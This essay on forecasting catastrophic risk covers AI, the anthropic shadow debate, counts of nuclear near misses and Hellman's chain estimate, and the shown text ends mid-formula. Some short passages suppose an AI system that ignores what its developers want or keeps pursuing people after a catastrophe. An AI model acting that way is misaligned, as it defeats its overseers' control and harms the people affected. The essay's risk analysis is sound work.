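People use AI systems every day, so AI has no record of non-use. The closest equivalent is the period without an AI catastrophe, which is nearly four years if counted from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. For four years without a catastrophe, Laplace's rule gives an annual risk of 17% and the Jeffreys prior gives 10%. The 95% upper bound is 53%. The two estimates come almost entirely from the imaginary data that each formula adds to the record. Laplace's rule would give the same 17% whether a catastrophe was defined as killing a million people or a tenth of humanity.

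ChatGPT's harmless first year is also poor evidence about today's AI models, which can do far more than the original. The early decades without nuclear use, by contrast, are still informative because a hydrogen bomb from 1960 could destroy a city as surely as a modern one.

Using the nuclear rate to fill the gap makes sense only if whatever kept nuclear weapons unused also applies to AI. Deterrence could restrain some deliberate attacks. A government considering using AI to cripple another country's power grid would have to expect a response, at least if the victim could tell who was responsible. But deterrence only influences someone who is deciding whether to attack, so it cannot stop a company from releasing a dangerous model by mistake, or stop a system that ignores what its developers want.

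A taboo needs a clear line that everyone can see. According to Tannenwald, people once argued over whether nuclear weapons were wrong in themselves or only when used badly, and the first view eventually won. Because AI is useful in everyday life, people are unlikely to come to see the whole technology as wrong in itself. A narrower taboo is more plausible, such as one against letting an AI system decide to launch nuclear weapons. Even the nuclear taboo took years to form, though people had seen Hiroshima destroyed.

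Traditions of restraint grow out of repeated decisions to hold back. AI companies set the opposite precedent each time they release a more powerful model and nothing terrible follows. Fear for their reputation may still make large companies careful, but it has less influence on someone running a downloaded model anonymously. Luck may also explain part of AI's short record without disaster, and it gives no reason to expect that record to continue.

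If a single government gains an AI capability that no rival can match, 1945 is more relevant to whether it will use that capability than the 81 years since. The government would have little retaliation to fear and no tradition of non-use to break, much like the United States when it first had the bomb. The United States used the bomb three weeks after testing it, in the middle of a war, and then did not use it during the remaining four years of its monopoly, when it was at peace. With only that case to go on, a forecaster would have to know whether the government was at war.

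## Whether survival biases the record

Some people deny that the 81 years since Nagasaki are evidence of a low risk, at least for wars that could have killed everyone. *Anthropic Arguments and MAD* (2013) describes their argument against crediting deterrence with keeping the peace. They say the Cold War was an experiment in which success was the only result anyone could observe. *we live in the luckiest timeline* claims that survival gives "basically zero insight" into such risks.

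The argument goes as follows:

1. A nuclear war could have killed everyone.
2. If it had, nobody would now be counting the years without nuclear use.
3. Anyone who does count them will therefore find no such war in the past, whether the risk was high or low.
4. If people would observe the same thing in either case, the observation is no evidence about the risk.

Critics mostly accept the first three steps, at least for a war that leaves no survivors, and reject the fourth.

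### The calculation

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom named the effect in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), which deals mainly with natural disasters such as asteroid impacts and giant volcanic eruptions. If a 100 km asteroid had struck Earth in the last million years, no one would be here to look for its crater, so the absence of such a crater doesn't show that these asteroids are rare. The paper lists global nuclear war among the dangers that could end humanity, but does not apply its formula to nuclear war.

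Its simplest model has one possible catastrophe. Let P be the chance that the catastrophe happens in some past period, and Q the chance that humanity survives if it does. The probability that people alive today have the catastrophe in their past is

PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

The paper's example is an eruption with a probability of P = 0.5 and a chance of human survival, if it happens, of Q = 0.1. Among 200 planets like Earth, the eruption would strike 100 and wipe out the people on 90. Of the 110 planets still inhabited, 10 would have had an eruption, so survivors would estimate its probability at 1 in 11. The true probability is 1 in 2, which is 5.5 times as high. The ratio of the true probability to the survivors' estimate grows without limit as Q approaches zero, so the paper advises "no confidence in historically based probability estimates" for events certain to kill everyone.

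### Why survival is still evidence

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts this arithmetic but denies that survivors should multiply their estimates by 5.5. Survivors will find a frequency of 1 in 11 if P is one half, but a forecaster doesn't know P and must estimate it. Survival is evidence for a lower P, because dangerous planets are less likely to have survivors.

Suppose a forecaster in 1945 thought the chance of a nuclear war killing everyone by 2026 was either 10% or 90%, and that the two were equally likely. Out of 100 worlds at each level of risk, 90 of the safer ones and 10 of the more dangerous ones would still have people in 2026. Someone alive in 2026 should therefore be 90% confident of living in one of the safer worlds.

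Stuart Armstrong makes the same point in *Anthropics made easy?*, and reports that five of the seven people he asked at or around a conference got it wrong. He thinks they confused two probabilities. Given that people are discussing the Cold War, the probability that humanity survived it is 1, however dangerous it was. But the forecaster wants the probability that the Cold War was safe given that humanity survived, which is higher than the probability before taking survival into account.

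The same reasoning works when some catastrophes leave survivors. Suppose people look back over 20 equal periods, know that each eruption has a 90% chance of killing everyone, and find eruptions in about 1 period in 11. If they take their survival for granted, a true rate of 1 in 2 fits this record best. But at that rate humanity would have had only about a 1 in 156,000 chance of surviving all 20 periods, compared with about 18% at a true rate of 1 in 11. Thomas shows that the correction for missing disasters and the evidence from survival cancel out, so the observed frequency is a fair estimate of the true rate. He calls it base-rate neglect to make the correction while ignoring survival as evidence about the rate.

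Thomas also explains why the comparison with ordinary survivorship bias is misleading. If a researcher seeks out ten centenarians who eat a Mediterranean diet, their long lives are little evidence for the diet, because the researcher would have found centenarians whether or not it works. If the researcher had picked ten young people on the diet at random and all of them had reached 100, that would be good evidence for it. The shadow argument assumes that humanity is like the first group. Thomas thinks this assumption needs an argument, and that a closer look at the case supports the opposite view.

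To test whether it matters that survivors would not exist if the outcome had been different, Thomas imagines Jill, a Martian who faces no risk of extinction, studying Earth's history. Jill would exist whatever happened on Earth, so she can count its survival as evidence that eruptions are rare. Jack, on Earth, knows everything Jill knows about both planets. The only other relevant thing he knows is that he is Jack, which doesn't make any particular eruption rate more likely. He and Jill should therefore give the same estimate.

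Toby Crisford reached a similar conclusion in *Against Anthropic Shadow* (2022), using an example in which a catastrophe kills no one but may permanently turn the sky green. People under a blue sky will have had fewer catastrophes than average, but once they have counted those catastrophes, the colour of the sky gives them no further information about the rate. One reader objected that in a true analogy nobody could live under a green sky, so the calculation should take the blue sky as given, but later withdrew the argument.

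### The assumption that divides the two sides

For nuclear war, the disagreement comes down to one factor in an equation. Let p be the annual probability of nuclear war and d the share of such wars that leave no observers. If p and d stay constant, the chance of 81 years without war is

(1 − p)^81 = (1 − pd)^81 × [(1 − p) / (1 − pd)]^81

The first factor on the right is the chance that anyone is still alive. The second is the chance that, if people are alive, they find no war in their past. Thomas uses both, so d cancels out. The shadow argument uses only the second, because it takes the existence of observers in 2026 as given.

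The two sides therefore disagree about how to set the prior for p. Believers in the anthropic shadow set it taking for granted that they are alive today, so they never update on survival, while critics set it without assuming survival and then count survival as evidence. A similar dispute exists about the origin of life. *Does the Actuality of Life Favor Many Actual Histories?* (2026) grants that nobody could observe a lifeless world, but argues that this alone doesn't explain why life exists.

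Crisford tests the assumption with a thought experiment about Russian roulette. One gun fires 999 times in 1,000 and another fires once in 1,000. A player picks one at random, pulls the trigger and survives. If survival were no evidence about which gun the player had picked, the player should be equally willing to use either gun for a second round. But players who keep the same gun have about a 50% chance of surviving both rounds, while those who switch have about a 1 in 1,000 chance, because they are certain to use the dangerous gun once.

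Most of the later exchange took place in the comments on Rose (2024), a forum post with the same title as Thomas's paper, *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*. Scott Alexander, a blogger, asked whether Thomas was implicitly relying on the self-indication assumption, a rule that favours worlds with more observers. Under its main rival, the self-sampling assumption, people reason as if they had been picked at random from all the observers in their world.

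A commenter, Trammell, replied with an example in which the two rules agree. A world lasts at most two years, with one observer in each year. The chance of extinction after the first year is either 1/2 or 1/10, and both values seem equally likely at the start. Under either rule, the observer in the second year should lower the probability of the higher risk from 50% to 5/14, or about 36%. To keep it at 50%, the observer would have to assume that a date was chosen first, and then a world with somebody alive on that date. Trammell doubted that anyone endorses such a rule.

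Lukas Finnveden pointed out that the rules diverge if two planets are at risk. The self-sampling assumption then gives 38.5%, while the self-indication assumption still gives about 36%, both well below 50%. Trammell attributed the difference to the doomsday argument, a separate argument that people should expect fewer future observers because they would otherwise be surprisingly early in history. *Apocalypse Now?* (2016) uses that argument to put the annual risk of global catastrophe above 0.2%. The doomsday argument can raise a risk estimate, but it does not show that a record without catastrophes is uninformative.

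Will Howard raised a more practical objection, using a game in which players repeatedly draw balls from a jar and are eliminated if they draw a red one. Anyone still playing has seen only green balls and will think the jar is safe, so he expected survivors to take too many risks. He withdrew the objection after realising that survivors are more likely than eliminated players to have safe jars, and after a simulation supported the ordinary calculation.

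Crisford could make the argument for an anthropic shadow work only by assuming that there are many inhabited planets and that people should compare themselves only with observers at the same point in their planets' histories. It is hard to say what "the same point" means for aliens. Bostrom himself says in *Anthropic Bias* that respectable conclusions of this kind should not depend heavily on which observers people compare themselves with, but the shadow does.

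Thomas's analysis also rests on a contestable assumption, that people who know who they are should match their beliefs to the known chances, such as 50% for a fair coin they haven't yet seen land. Some philosophers would instead apply that rule to an imagined person who doesn't yet know which observer they are, and the two approaches can conflict when the coin affects how many people exist. But Trammell's example shows that rejecting Thomas's rule does not by itself bring back the anthropic shadow. Thomas and Crisford have the better case, and forecasters should count survival as evidence.

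### Most nuclear wars would leave survivors

The bias would be limited even if the shadow argument were right. Nuclear weapons have not been used in war since 1945, even in a small attack, and a single bomb dropped on a ship or an airfield would have left nearly everyone alive to record it. In the late 1940s the United States had too few weapons to kill everyone. Even in a large war, many places might escape attack.

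A commenter on *nuclear war anthropics* argues that if nuclear war had been very likely, many possible histories would contain wars that people survived, and observers might well expect to find themselves in one of those. The absence of smaller nuclear wars is therefore evidence about the risk, even if the absence of extinction is not. *Anthropics doesn't explain why the Cold War stayed Cold* adds that if observers were unlikely to find themselves in histories with severe setbacks, the two world wars would be hard to explain.

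The table shows how far the shadow could move estimates based on 81 years without nuclear use. The calculation uses the second factor of the equation and Laplace's starting assumption, and it assumes that the share of wars that leave no observers is constant. The shares in the table are illustrative because nobody knows the true share.

| Share of nuclear wars that leave no observers | Annual probability if survival counts as evidence | Annual probability under the shadow | 95% upper bound under the shadow |
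|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2% | 1.2% | 3.6% |
| 1% | 1.2% | 1.2% | 3.7% |
| 10% | 1.2% | 1.3% | 4.0% |
| 50% | 1.2% | 2.3% | 7.0% |
| 90% | 1.2% | 8.7% | 27% |
| 100% | 1.2% | 50% | No limit |

If one nuclear war in ten left no observers, correcting for survival bias would raise the estimate by about a tenth, much less than the gap between Laplace's 1.2% and the 0.6% that the Jeffreys prior gives. If half left no observers, the estimate would roughly double. If all of them did, the record would have no effect, and the estimate would be 50%, the average of the starting assumption.

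The correction becomes larger if it also counts wars that kill some observers but not all. Another commenter on *nuclear war anthropics* guesses that a war killing a billion people would leave only a tenth as many people interested in questions like this one. If only those people count as observers, each such war removes 90% of them, and the estimate rises to 8.7%. If everyone counts, a billion deaths remove about an eighth of today's population, and the estimate is 1.4%. The estimate therefore depends heavily on who counts as an observer, which is the weakness Crisford identified.

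### Other technologies that could leave no observers

If Thomas is right, estimates of a technology's risk need no special correction even if its worst outcome would kill everyone. It is still a serious problem that people can never learn the frequency of such an outcome by counting. The count stays at zero until nobody is left, so estimates from it always depend heavily on the starting assumption.

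If the anthropic shadow argument is right, the size of the correction depends on the length of the record and the share of catastrophes that leave no observers. That share could be larger for AI than for nuclear war. Survivors of a nuclear war can try to rebuild once the weapons run out or the fighting stops, whereas an AI system acting against people could keep pursuing them. But the share also depends on what counts as an AI catastrophe. If 50 deaths are enough to count, nearly every catastrophe would leave almost everyone alive. An AI that outlived humanity might also examine the record, and it is unclear whether it would then count as an observer.

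Correcting for survival bias changes the estimate less for AI than for nuclear weapons, because AI's four years without a catastrophe had done little to lower the starting assumption. Laplace's rule gives 17% a year for AI. If half of AI catastrophes left no observers, the correction would raise that to about 22%, and if nine in ten did, to about 35%. The nine-in-ten case doubles the AI estimate but raises the nuclear estimate about sevenfold.

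The anthropic shadow is no reason to expect a disaster that saves people by delaying AGI. A forecaster knows that people have survived until now but not that they will survive the next decade, so future survival can't be part of the evidence. Some people still apply the shadow to future events. *crosspost anthropic shadow geopolitics*, a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses a disaster short of extinction that delays AGI by years or decades, such as AI-linked bioterrorism or a war between the United States and China over Taiwan.

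Forecasters who remain unsure whether survival biases the record can look for evidence that doesn't depend on their own survival. Tegmark and Bostrom did this in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (2005) for events that could destroy all the planets in a region of space. If such events were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early, but Earth formed fairly late. They concluded, with 95% confidence, that such events happen less than once every 2.5 billion years on average. Thomas thinks this indirect method is unnecessary and gets a stronger limit, about once every 4.5 billion years, from the time that has passed without such an event. AI forecasters have no comparable set of other planets to study, but incidents that leave survivors to report them can supply some of the missing evidence.

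## What counts as a nuclear near miss

A nuclear near miss is an event that could have led to the use of nuclear weapons but did not. Near misses are more common than nuclear wars and leave witnesses, so forecasters can try to count them. *Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, 2014), a report for the British think tank Chatham House, describes 13 cases of "near nuclear use". *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) lists 60 incidents, including the one nuclear war. In *“On the Brink”—Really?*, Tertrais (2017) argues that nothing since the Second World War has come close. These researchers disagree partly about what happened and partly about which events to count.

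### Events that resemble near misses

Many false alarms end as soon as someone checks them. In 1960 a new American warning system reported the rising moon as a Soviet missile attack, with 99.9% certainty. Officers had no other sign of an attack, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was visiting New York, so they concluded that the system was wrong.

A crisis is a period of high tension between states, and it may include several near misses or none. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) finds little agreement among scholars about how nuclear crises work, so a forecaster who counts crises has a second unsettled definition to deal with.

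Deliberate nuclear threats belong in a separate count from near misses because the leaders who make them still control their weapons. In October 1969, President Nixon put American nuclear forces on high alert, apparently to make Moscow think he was unstable. Cases in which leaders consider using nuclear weapons and decide against it also belong in a separate count, because they involve no mistake for anyone to catch. During the 1973 Arab–Israeli war, Israel's defence minister reportedly proposed preparing a nuclear demonstration, and Prime Minister Golda Meir refused.

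Weapons accidents, such as a bomb falling from a damaged aircraft, could cause an explosion without anyone deciding to attack. They count as near misses only if another country might mistake them for an attack.

Three tests help to pick out the near misses:

1. **Safeguards.** Was there at most one remaining check that could have prevented a launch, such as one person's consent?
2. **Authority.** Did the mistake reach someone with the authority or the physical means to launch?
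3. **Doubt.** Did the uncertainty last as long as the time available to decide? Soviet leaders in 1983 would have had eight to ten minutes to respond to a missile attack.

These thresholds are judgments, and a forecaster who loosens them will find more near misses.

### Four false warnings

On 9 November 1979 a technician at NORAD, the North American air defence command, mistakenly loaded a training tape into a working computer, which showed a major Soviet attack. American missile crews went on high alert and bombers prepared to take off. Radar and satellites showed no attack, and officers ended their emergency conference after six minutes. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, wrote to President Carter to ask what kind of mechanism allowed such incidents. In a now declassified memo, a State Department official said that false alerts like this were "not a rare occurrence" and that the complacency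 about them disturbed him.

A faulty computer chip caused another alarm on 3 June 1980. According to Lewis and colleagues, General William Odom telephoned Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at 2:26 a.m. to report that 220 Soviet missiles were on their way. He called again to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from informing the president when Odom called a third time and said no other warning system had detected them.

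Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet warning centre on the night of 25 September 1983 when a satellite system reported five American missiles. The rules required him to report an attack at once. He thought five missiles were too few for a first strike, and the system could not pick out their trails, so he told his superiors that it was a false alarm. It became clear only 15 to 20 minutes later that he was right. The satellite had picked up sunlight reflected off clouds.

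Petrov could not launch anything himself. People disagree about what would have happened if he had reported an attack, and Lewis and colleagues accept that a more senior officer might also have judged the alarm false.

On 25 January 1995 Russian radar detected a rocket off northern Norway that was carrying scientific instruments but looked like a submarine-launched missile. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but nobody had told the radar operators. Russian nuclear forces went on alert for about eight minutes, and President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had activated the briefcase used to authorise a nuclear launch. This alarm reached a higher level of command than the other three, but Russian satellites detected no further launches, and Yeltsin would still have had to order a nuclear launch.

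### The submarine, the spy plane and the exercise

Around 27 October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, American ships dropped practice depth charges to force B-59, a Soviet submarine armed with a nuclear torpedo, to surface. The United States had told Moscow about these charges, but nobody had told the crew, who had been out of contact for two days and did not know whether war had begun. Vadim Orlov, an officer on board, recalled the captain, Valentin Savitsky, saying, "We're going to blast them now!" In the best-known version, Savitsky wanted to fire the torpedo and his second captain, Vasili Arkhipov, refused.

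Other evidence makes the incident look less dangerous. The submarine's communications officer later said that Arkhipov had helped calm the captain down, but that they had never been close to firing deliberately. Sources also conflict on whether the crew could fire without orders from Moscow. Lewis and colleagues say the crew could if depth charges broke open the hull or if the submarine came under fire on the surface, but the damage they report is to its radio antennas.

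Savitsky reportedly ordered the torpedo readied, but that would not prove that he meant to use it. On another submarine, B-130, the captain gave a similar order mainly because he feared that the political officer would report him for hesitating.

A less famous incident on 27 October fits the tests better. Charles Maultsby, flying an American U-2 spy plane, got lost near the North Pole and spent well over an hour in Soviet airspace. Soviet fighters chased him, and two American F-102 fighters took off to escort him home. Because of the crisis, the F-102s carried nuclear air-to-air missiles. Only the president could authorise their use, but each pilot could fire one by pressing a few buttons. If the American and Soviet fighters had met, one pilot's discipline might have been the only thing preventing a nuclear launch.

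Able Archer, a NATO exercise held from 7 to 11 November 1983, is the hardest case to judge. It rehearsed the procedures for a nuclear attack at a time when Soviet leaders feared a real one. On 5 November Moscow told its intelligence officers in London to watch for alerts at military bases. Three or four days later it cabled them that American bases had gone on alert, which was untrue. Soviet forces put some nuclear bombers on runway alert.

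Nobody has established whether Soviet leaders believed an attack was coming or how close they were to ordering one themselves. Some evidence suggests that the chief of the Soviet General Staff moved to a wartime bunker on 2 November, but that was five days before the exercise began, so he may have been responding to the wider tension.

| Incident | At most one safeguard left? | Reached someone able to launch? | Doubt lasted as long as the time to decide? |
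|---|---|---|---|
| B-59, 1962 | Disputed | Yes, though their authority is disputed | Yes |
| U-2 over Soviet territory, 1962 | Yes, if the fighters had met | Yes | Yes |
| Training tape, 1979 | No | No | No |
| Computer chip, 1980 | No | No, but nearly | Probably not |
| Petrov, 1983 | No | No | Yes |
| Able Archer, 1983 | Unknown | Disputed | Disputed |
| Norwegian rocket, 1995 | No | Yes | Barely |

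The two strongest candidates happened at almost the same time, in the worst days of the Cuban Missile Crisis. The alarms of 1979 and 1980 were serious failures of equipment and procedure, but other sensors showed that they were false before they reached the president. The Norwegian rocket would also count if a forecaster required only that a mistake reach someone able to launch.

### Cases since 2022

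In March 2022 India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile that landed in Pakistan. Pakistan did not fire back, and there is no public sign that either government considered using nuclear weapons.

The most alarming report since then is in the online essay *We know you are contemplating the use of tactical nuclear weapons*, which says American intelligence thought in October 2022 that there was a 50% chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons if Ukraine encircled and destroyed the Russian army near Kherson. Russia withdrew those troops the next month. Even if the essay is right, Kherson was a dangerous crisis but not a near miss, because nuclear use would have been a deliberate choice and the condition for it never arose.

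After India and Pakistan fought in May 2025, President Trump said that the United States had "stopped a nuclear conflict". Perkovich (2026) reports that specialists on India and Pakistan found that neither country had made a nuclear threat or thought the other had.

None of these cases clearly passes the tests, although important details of some earlier incidents took decades to come out.

### Why the lists differ

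Lewis and colleagues leave out weapons accidents and concentrate on misjudgement and misperception. They exclude the Berlin crisis of 1961, for example, because they think both sides were making calculated moves. But they don't apply this rule consistently. Their 13 cases include Israel's deliberations in 1973 and the alert of British bombers in October 1962, which was a precaution during a real crisis. Two members of the team, Lewis and Aghlani, later published a list of 12 cases, *12 Times We Came Close to Using Nuclear Weapons* (2016).

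Baum and colleagues wanted examples of every way a nuclear war might start. Of their 60 incidents, 29 are wars and crises in which a state might have chosen to use nuclear weapons, including the Second World War, in which the United States did. Another eight involve terrorists or a loss of control over weapons, including the Islamic State's attempt to buy "red mercury", a supposed nuclear material that does not exist. Three are weapons accidents. The remaining 20 are false alarms and other mistakes that might have led a government or its forces to use nuclear weapons.

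| Decade | Lewis and colleagues | Baum and colleagues, all incidents | Baum and colleagues, mistakes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940s, from 1945 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 1950s | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| 1960s | 4 | 20 | 12 |
| 1970s | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 1980s | 3 | 8 | 4 |
| 1990s | 3 | 9 | 1 |
| 2000s | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 2010s, to publication | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| Total | 13 | 60 | 20 |
| Average per decade | 1.9 | 8.3 | 2.8 |

Tertrais's position implies a near-miss rate of zero in every decade after the 1940s. A forecaster could agree with him and still accept all 60 incidents on the longest list as real events, because Baum and colleagues, who compiled it, decline to judge how close any incident came to war. Tertrais mainly disagrees with Lewis and colleagues, who think the world has been lucky.

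Without crises, terrorism and accidents, the two longer counts are fairly close, at about two or three per decade. But they are not independent, since Baum and colleagues used the Chatham House report as a source. Eleven of the report's 13 cases appear among their 60. The other two, the alert of British bombers and the U-2 flight, happened during the Cuban Missile Crisis. Their list has an entry for the crisis as a whole and four more for mistakes made during it, but none for these two.

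Three of the 13 Chatham House cases and four of the 20 mistakes happened during the Cuban missile crisis, so how a forecaster counts that crisis matters a good deal. A forecaster who treats these as separate accidents makes one fortnight look like several independent warnings. Historians have also studied that fortnight very closely, so they may have found mistakes that would have gone unnoticed in a quieter month.

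### What distorts the record

Governments keep most information about their nuclear forces secret, partly to protect those forces and partly to avoid embarrassment. In a study of French nuclear command, IST (2024) says some countries' records are more open because people there can ask for documents to be declassified and independent researchers have long experience of checking official claims. Countries that reveal more can therefore look more careless than those that reveal less.

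In 13 of the 20 mistakes, the people who might have overreacted were American. In five they were Soviet or Russian, and France and Israel account for one each. None involves Chinese, Indian, Pakistani or North Korean forces. Baum and colleagues expect they found a larger share of American incidents than of other countries' incidents. General Valery Yarynich, a former head of Soviet nuclear command, said false alarms were frequent because the warning equipment was unreliable. If Soviet and Russian forces had made only as many mistakes as the Americans, the total would rise from 20 to 28.

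Delays in releasing information make recent decades look safer. The full details of Petrov's alarm came out only many years later, and credible testimony about Israel's deliberations took about forty years to emerge. The fall in the counts since the 1960s may therefore reflect closed archives as well as better equipment. The counts include no near misses from the 1950s partly because the missile warning systems behind many later false alarms did not yet exist.

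Some of the most dramatic incidents are known from very few witnesses. John Bordne, who served with an American missile unit on Okinawa, said that in October 1962 his crew received an order to launch 32 nuclear missiles, questioned it, and then heard it withdrawn. This would be one of the clearest near misses on record, but others dispute his account, and the incident may never have happened.

Stories also become more dramatic as people repeat them. Beard, a researcher on human extinction, calls Able Archer a "live fire" exercise, although it was a simulation. Accounts of B-59 often credit Arkhipov alone, but Orlov suggested that the political officer also helped change the captain's mind. The U-2 incident, which has no obvious hero, is much less well known.

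Lewis and colleagues conclude that individual judgment has repeatedly prevented disaster, often when people broke the rules. But they chose their cases partly to study human judgment, so the list can't show how often judgment mattered compared with ordinary safeguards. Rodriguez, writing for Rethink Priorities, noticed that many false alarms ended when officers checked other sensors and found no attack. She considers this very weak evidence that the safeguards work.

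Bennett, who also studies nuclear close calls, expects every public list of them to remain incomplete, but suggests that a better list could set a lower limit on nuclear risk. For that, people would have to agree that the incidents on the list really were close. Secrecy keeps some incidents off the lists, but loose definitions and exaggerated stories inflate the count, and nobody knows which error is larger.

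## From near misses to an annual probability of nuclear war

A count of near misses gives only half of what a forecaster needs to estimate the risk of nuclear war. The other half is the chance that an incident of that kind ends in war. The usual model starts from an initiating event, such as a false alarm or a crisis between nuclear powers, and multiplies how often such events happen by the chance that each safeguard then fails:

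annual rate of nuclear war = initiating events per year × P(first safeguard fails) × … × P(last safeguard fails)

Each probability after the first is conditional on the earlier safeguards having failed. The result is a hazard rate, so if war can start in several ways, the total rate is the sum of the rates for each.

Suppose that warning systems produce two serious false alarms a year and that officers fail to catch one in ten. About once every five years, a national leader would then hear of an attack that was not happening. If leaders launched missiles in half of these cases, the rate of nuclear war would be about 10% a year. If they launched in one case out of 100, the rate would be 0.2%, and in one out of 1,000, 0.02%. Forecasters can count the alarms and see how often officers catch them. But no leader has ever launched because of a false alarm, and very few have had to decide whether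 to, so forecasters have to guess how often leaders would launch. In this example, guesses ranging from half of cases to one in 1,000 change the annual rate by a factor of 500.

### What partial failures can reveal

Hellman compares each year of nuclear deterrence to a coin toss in which heads means war. Every toss so far has come up tails, but a year with a near miss is like a toss in which the coin teetered on its edge before falling, and we can learn more about the risk of war from it than from an uneventful year.

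His example from engineering is the Concorde, which had no fatal crash until July 2000. That crash happened in four steps: a tyre burst, the burst ruptured a fuel tank, the leaking fuel caught fire, and the fire brought the plane down. Concorde tyres had been failing ten to a hundred times as often as those of slower airliners, and more than a tenth of the failures had punctured a fuel tank. An analyst could have estimated the probabilities of the last two steps from fires on other aircraft and recognized the danger before the crash.

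There is much less comparable evidence for nuclear war. Hellman suggests using war games and failures of deterrence before the nuclear age, such as the outbreak of the First World War. In 2018 General John Hyten, who then commanded American nuclear forces, described a war game that ended in global nuclear war. But players in a war game lose nothing by escalating, and the leaders of 1914 did not expect their cities to be destroyed within hours. Both sources are therefore much weaker evidence about a nuclear crisis than a fuel fire on another jet is about the Concorde.

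### Hellman's chain

In 2008 Hellman could find no published estimate of how often nuclear deterrence fails, so he made one. To keep it simple, he considered only crises over Cuba. He later explained the steps to his students in Stanford University's *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis*:

1. Between 1960 and 2010, three events could have set off a crisis over Cuba, or 6% a year. They were the American deployment of missiles in Turkey, President Reagan's threats to blockade Cuba again in the 1980s, and American plans for missile defences in eastern Europe.
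2. One of the three led to a crisis. A one-in-three chance brings the rate of crises to 2% a year.
3. Hellman judged that such a crisis had a 10% to 50% chance of leading to nuclear use, which gives 0.2% to 1% a year.
4. He gave the same 10% to 50% chance that nuclear use would grow into a full-scale war. The final range is 0.02% to 0.5% a year.

Hellman calls this range a lower bound because he left out every other cause of war. Even so, he calculated that the risk was equal to that of living among 200 to 5,000 modern nuclear power stations. In his later chapter, he recalls that the third step's range started at 1%, but that would have made the bottom of the final range 0.002%. His published figures fit only a range that starts at 10%.

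Multiplying the first two steps, three events in 50 years and one crisis in three events, gives one crisis in 50 years. The number of events cancels out, so if Hellman had found six such events, the second step would have been one in six and the answer would have been the same. He later merged the two steps, reasoning that fewer parameters leave less room for error and unconscious bias.

A single crisis is also very little evidence about a rate. Hellman thinks anything from 1% to 4% a year is arguable, but the 95% confidence interval for one event in 50 years is far wider, from about 0.05% to 11%.

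### Kennedy's odds and Bundy's

Hellman relied on estimates from people who had lived through the Cuban Missile Crisis for the third step. Kennedy put the odds of war between one in three and even, while Bundy put them at one in a hundred. Even if we knew that such crises happen once every 50 years, these estimates would lead to very different annual risks.

| Chance that a crisis like 1962 leads to nuclear use | Annual probability | Chance over 50 years |
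|---|---|---|
| 1% (Bundy) | 0.02% | 1% |
| 10% (bottom of Hellman's range) | 0.2% | 10% |
| 33% (Kennedy's lower odds) | 0.7% | 28% |
| 50% (Kennedy's higher odds) | 1% | 39% |

Hellman discounts Bundy's figure because nobody in Washington knew that Soviet submarines near Cuba carried nuclear torpedoes, or that Soviet troops on the island had nuclear weapons to use against an invasion. Most of Kennedy's advisers favoured an invasion at first. McNamara, his defence secretary, later said that the Soviet troops would almost surely have responded to one with nuclear weapons. Another adviser, Douglas Dillon, admitted that not all the advisers had known in detail what an invasion would lead to, but said they had seen no real risk of a nuclear exchange.

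This is a good reason to distrust the optimists, but it doesn't show Kennedy was right, since he didn't know about these weapons either. Moscow had also ordered its commander in Cuba not to use nuclear weapons, a safeguard the Americans could not see. Hellman replies that the commander almost certainly had the physical means to use them anyway, and that on 27 October Soviet officers shot down an American spy plane over Cuba without the required permission.

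The two men spoke of "war", so it is also unclear whether their odds were for a conventional or a nuclear war. If Kennedy meant a full-scale nuclear war, his odds already cover Hellman's fourth step, and multiplying by a further 10% to 50% understates the risk. Hellman says he kept that step to avoid seeming alarmist.

In his later chapter, Hellman puts the risk of a major nuclear war at about 1% a year, with a range from a third of a percent to 3%. He chooses 1% by ruling out the orders of magnitude on either side, not by multiplying the probabilities of successive steps. He rejects 10% a year because 66 years without nuclear war would then have been very unlikely, and 0.1% because civilisation would then have to get through about 15 crises like the 1962 Cuban one in a thousand years.

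His case against the lower figure works only if Bundy was wrong, because with a 1% chance of war in each crisis, 15 crises would have only a 14% chance of leading to war. The annual estimate of 1% is also hard to get from major crises alone. One crisis in 66 years is 1.5% a year, so each would need about a two-in-three chance of ending in nuclear war, which is higher than Kennedy's highest estimate. In *CMC at 60* (2022), Hellman puts the chance of full-scale war from such a crisis at more than 10%. At exactly 10%, the annual risk would be only 0.15%. Lesser crises would have to account for the rest, and Hellman proposes including them but has not yet estimated their risk.

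*Time to Nuclear Armageddon* (Graves, 2019) counts incidents differently but reaches a similar figure. Graves, a statistician, uses only the Cuban Missile Crisis and Petrov's false alarm in 1983. From the 21 years between them and the next 36 years without another, he estimates one such incident every 57 years. He gives each a 30% to 60% chance of causing a nuclear war, and reports an 11% chance of war within 40 years. Those inputs imply about 27%, and the details of his calculation are in online supplements. It is also hard to justify giving Petrov's alarm, which never reached anyone able to launch, the same odds of causing a war as the missile crisis.

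### From false alarms to a launch

*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) uses false alarms instead of crises to estimate the chance that the United States or Russia launches missiles because it wrongly believes the other has attacked. The data come from NORAD, which handled possible attacks in three stages.

| Stage | What leads to it | Number in the United States, 1977 to 1983 |
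|---|---|---|
| Missile Display Conference | One type of sensor indicates an attack | 999, or between 43 and 255 a year |
| Threat Assessment Conference | A second type of sensor seems to confirm it | 6, with none or two in any year |
| Missile Attack Conference | Officers have high confidence in the warning and brief the president, who decides whether to launch | None known |

Most of the 43 to 255 alarms a year were therefore routine checks. In the model, Russian procedures are roughly equivalent, and the Norwegian rocket alarm of 1995 counts as the one known case in which a leader had to decide.

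During a crisis the model assumes that both countries accept weaker evidence. An alarm from a single type of sensor may then be enough, if officers can't explain it before time runs out. If clearing up an alarm takes y minutes on average and leaders have w minutes to decide, the chance that it is still unexplained at the deadline is

e^(−w/y)

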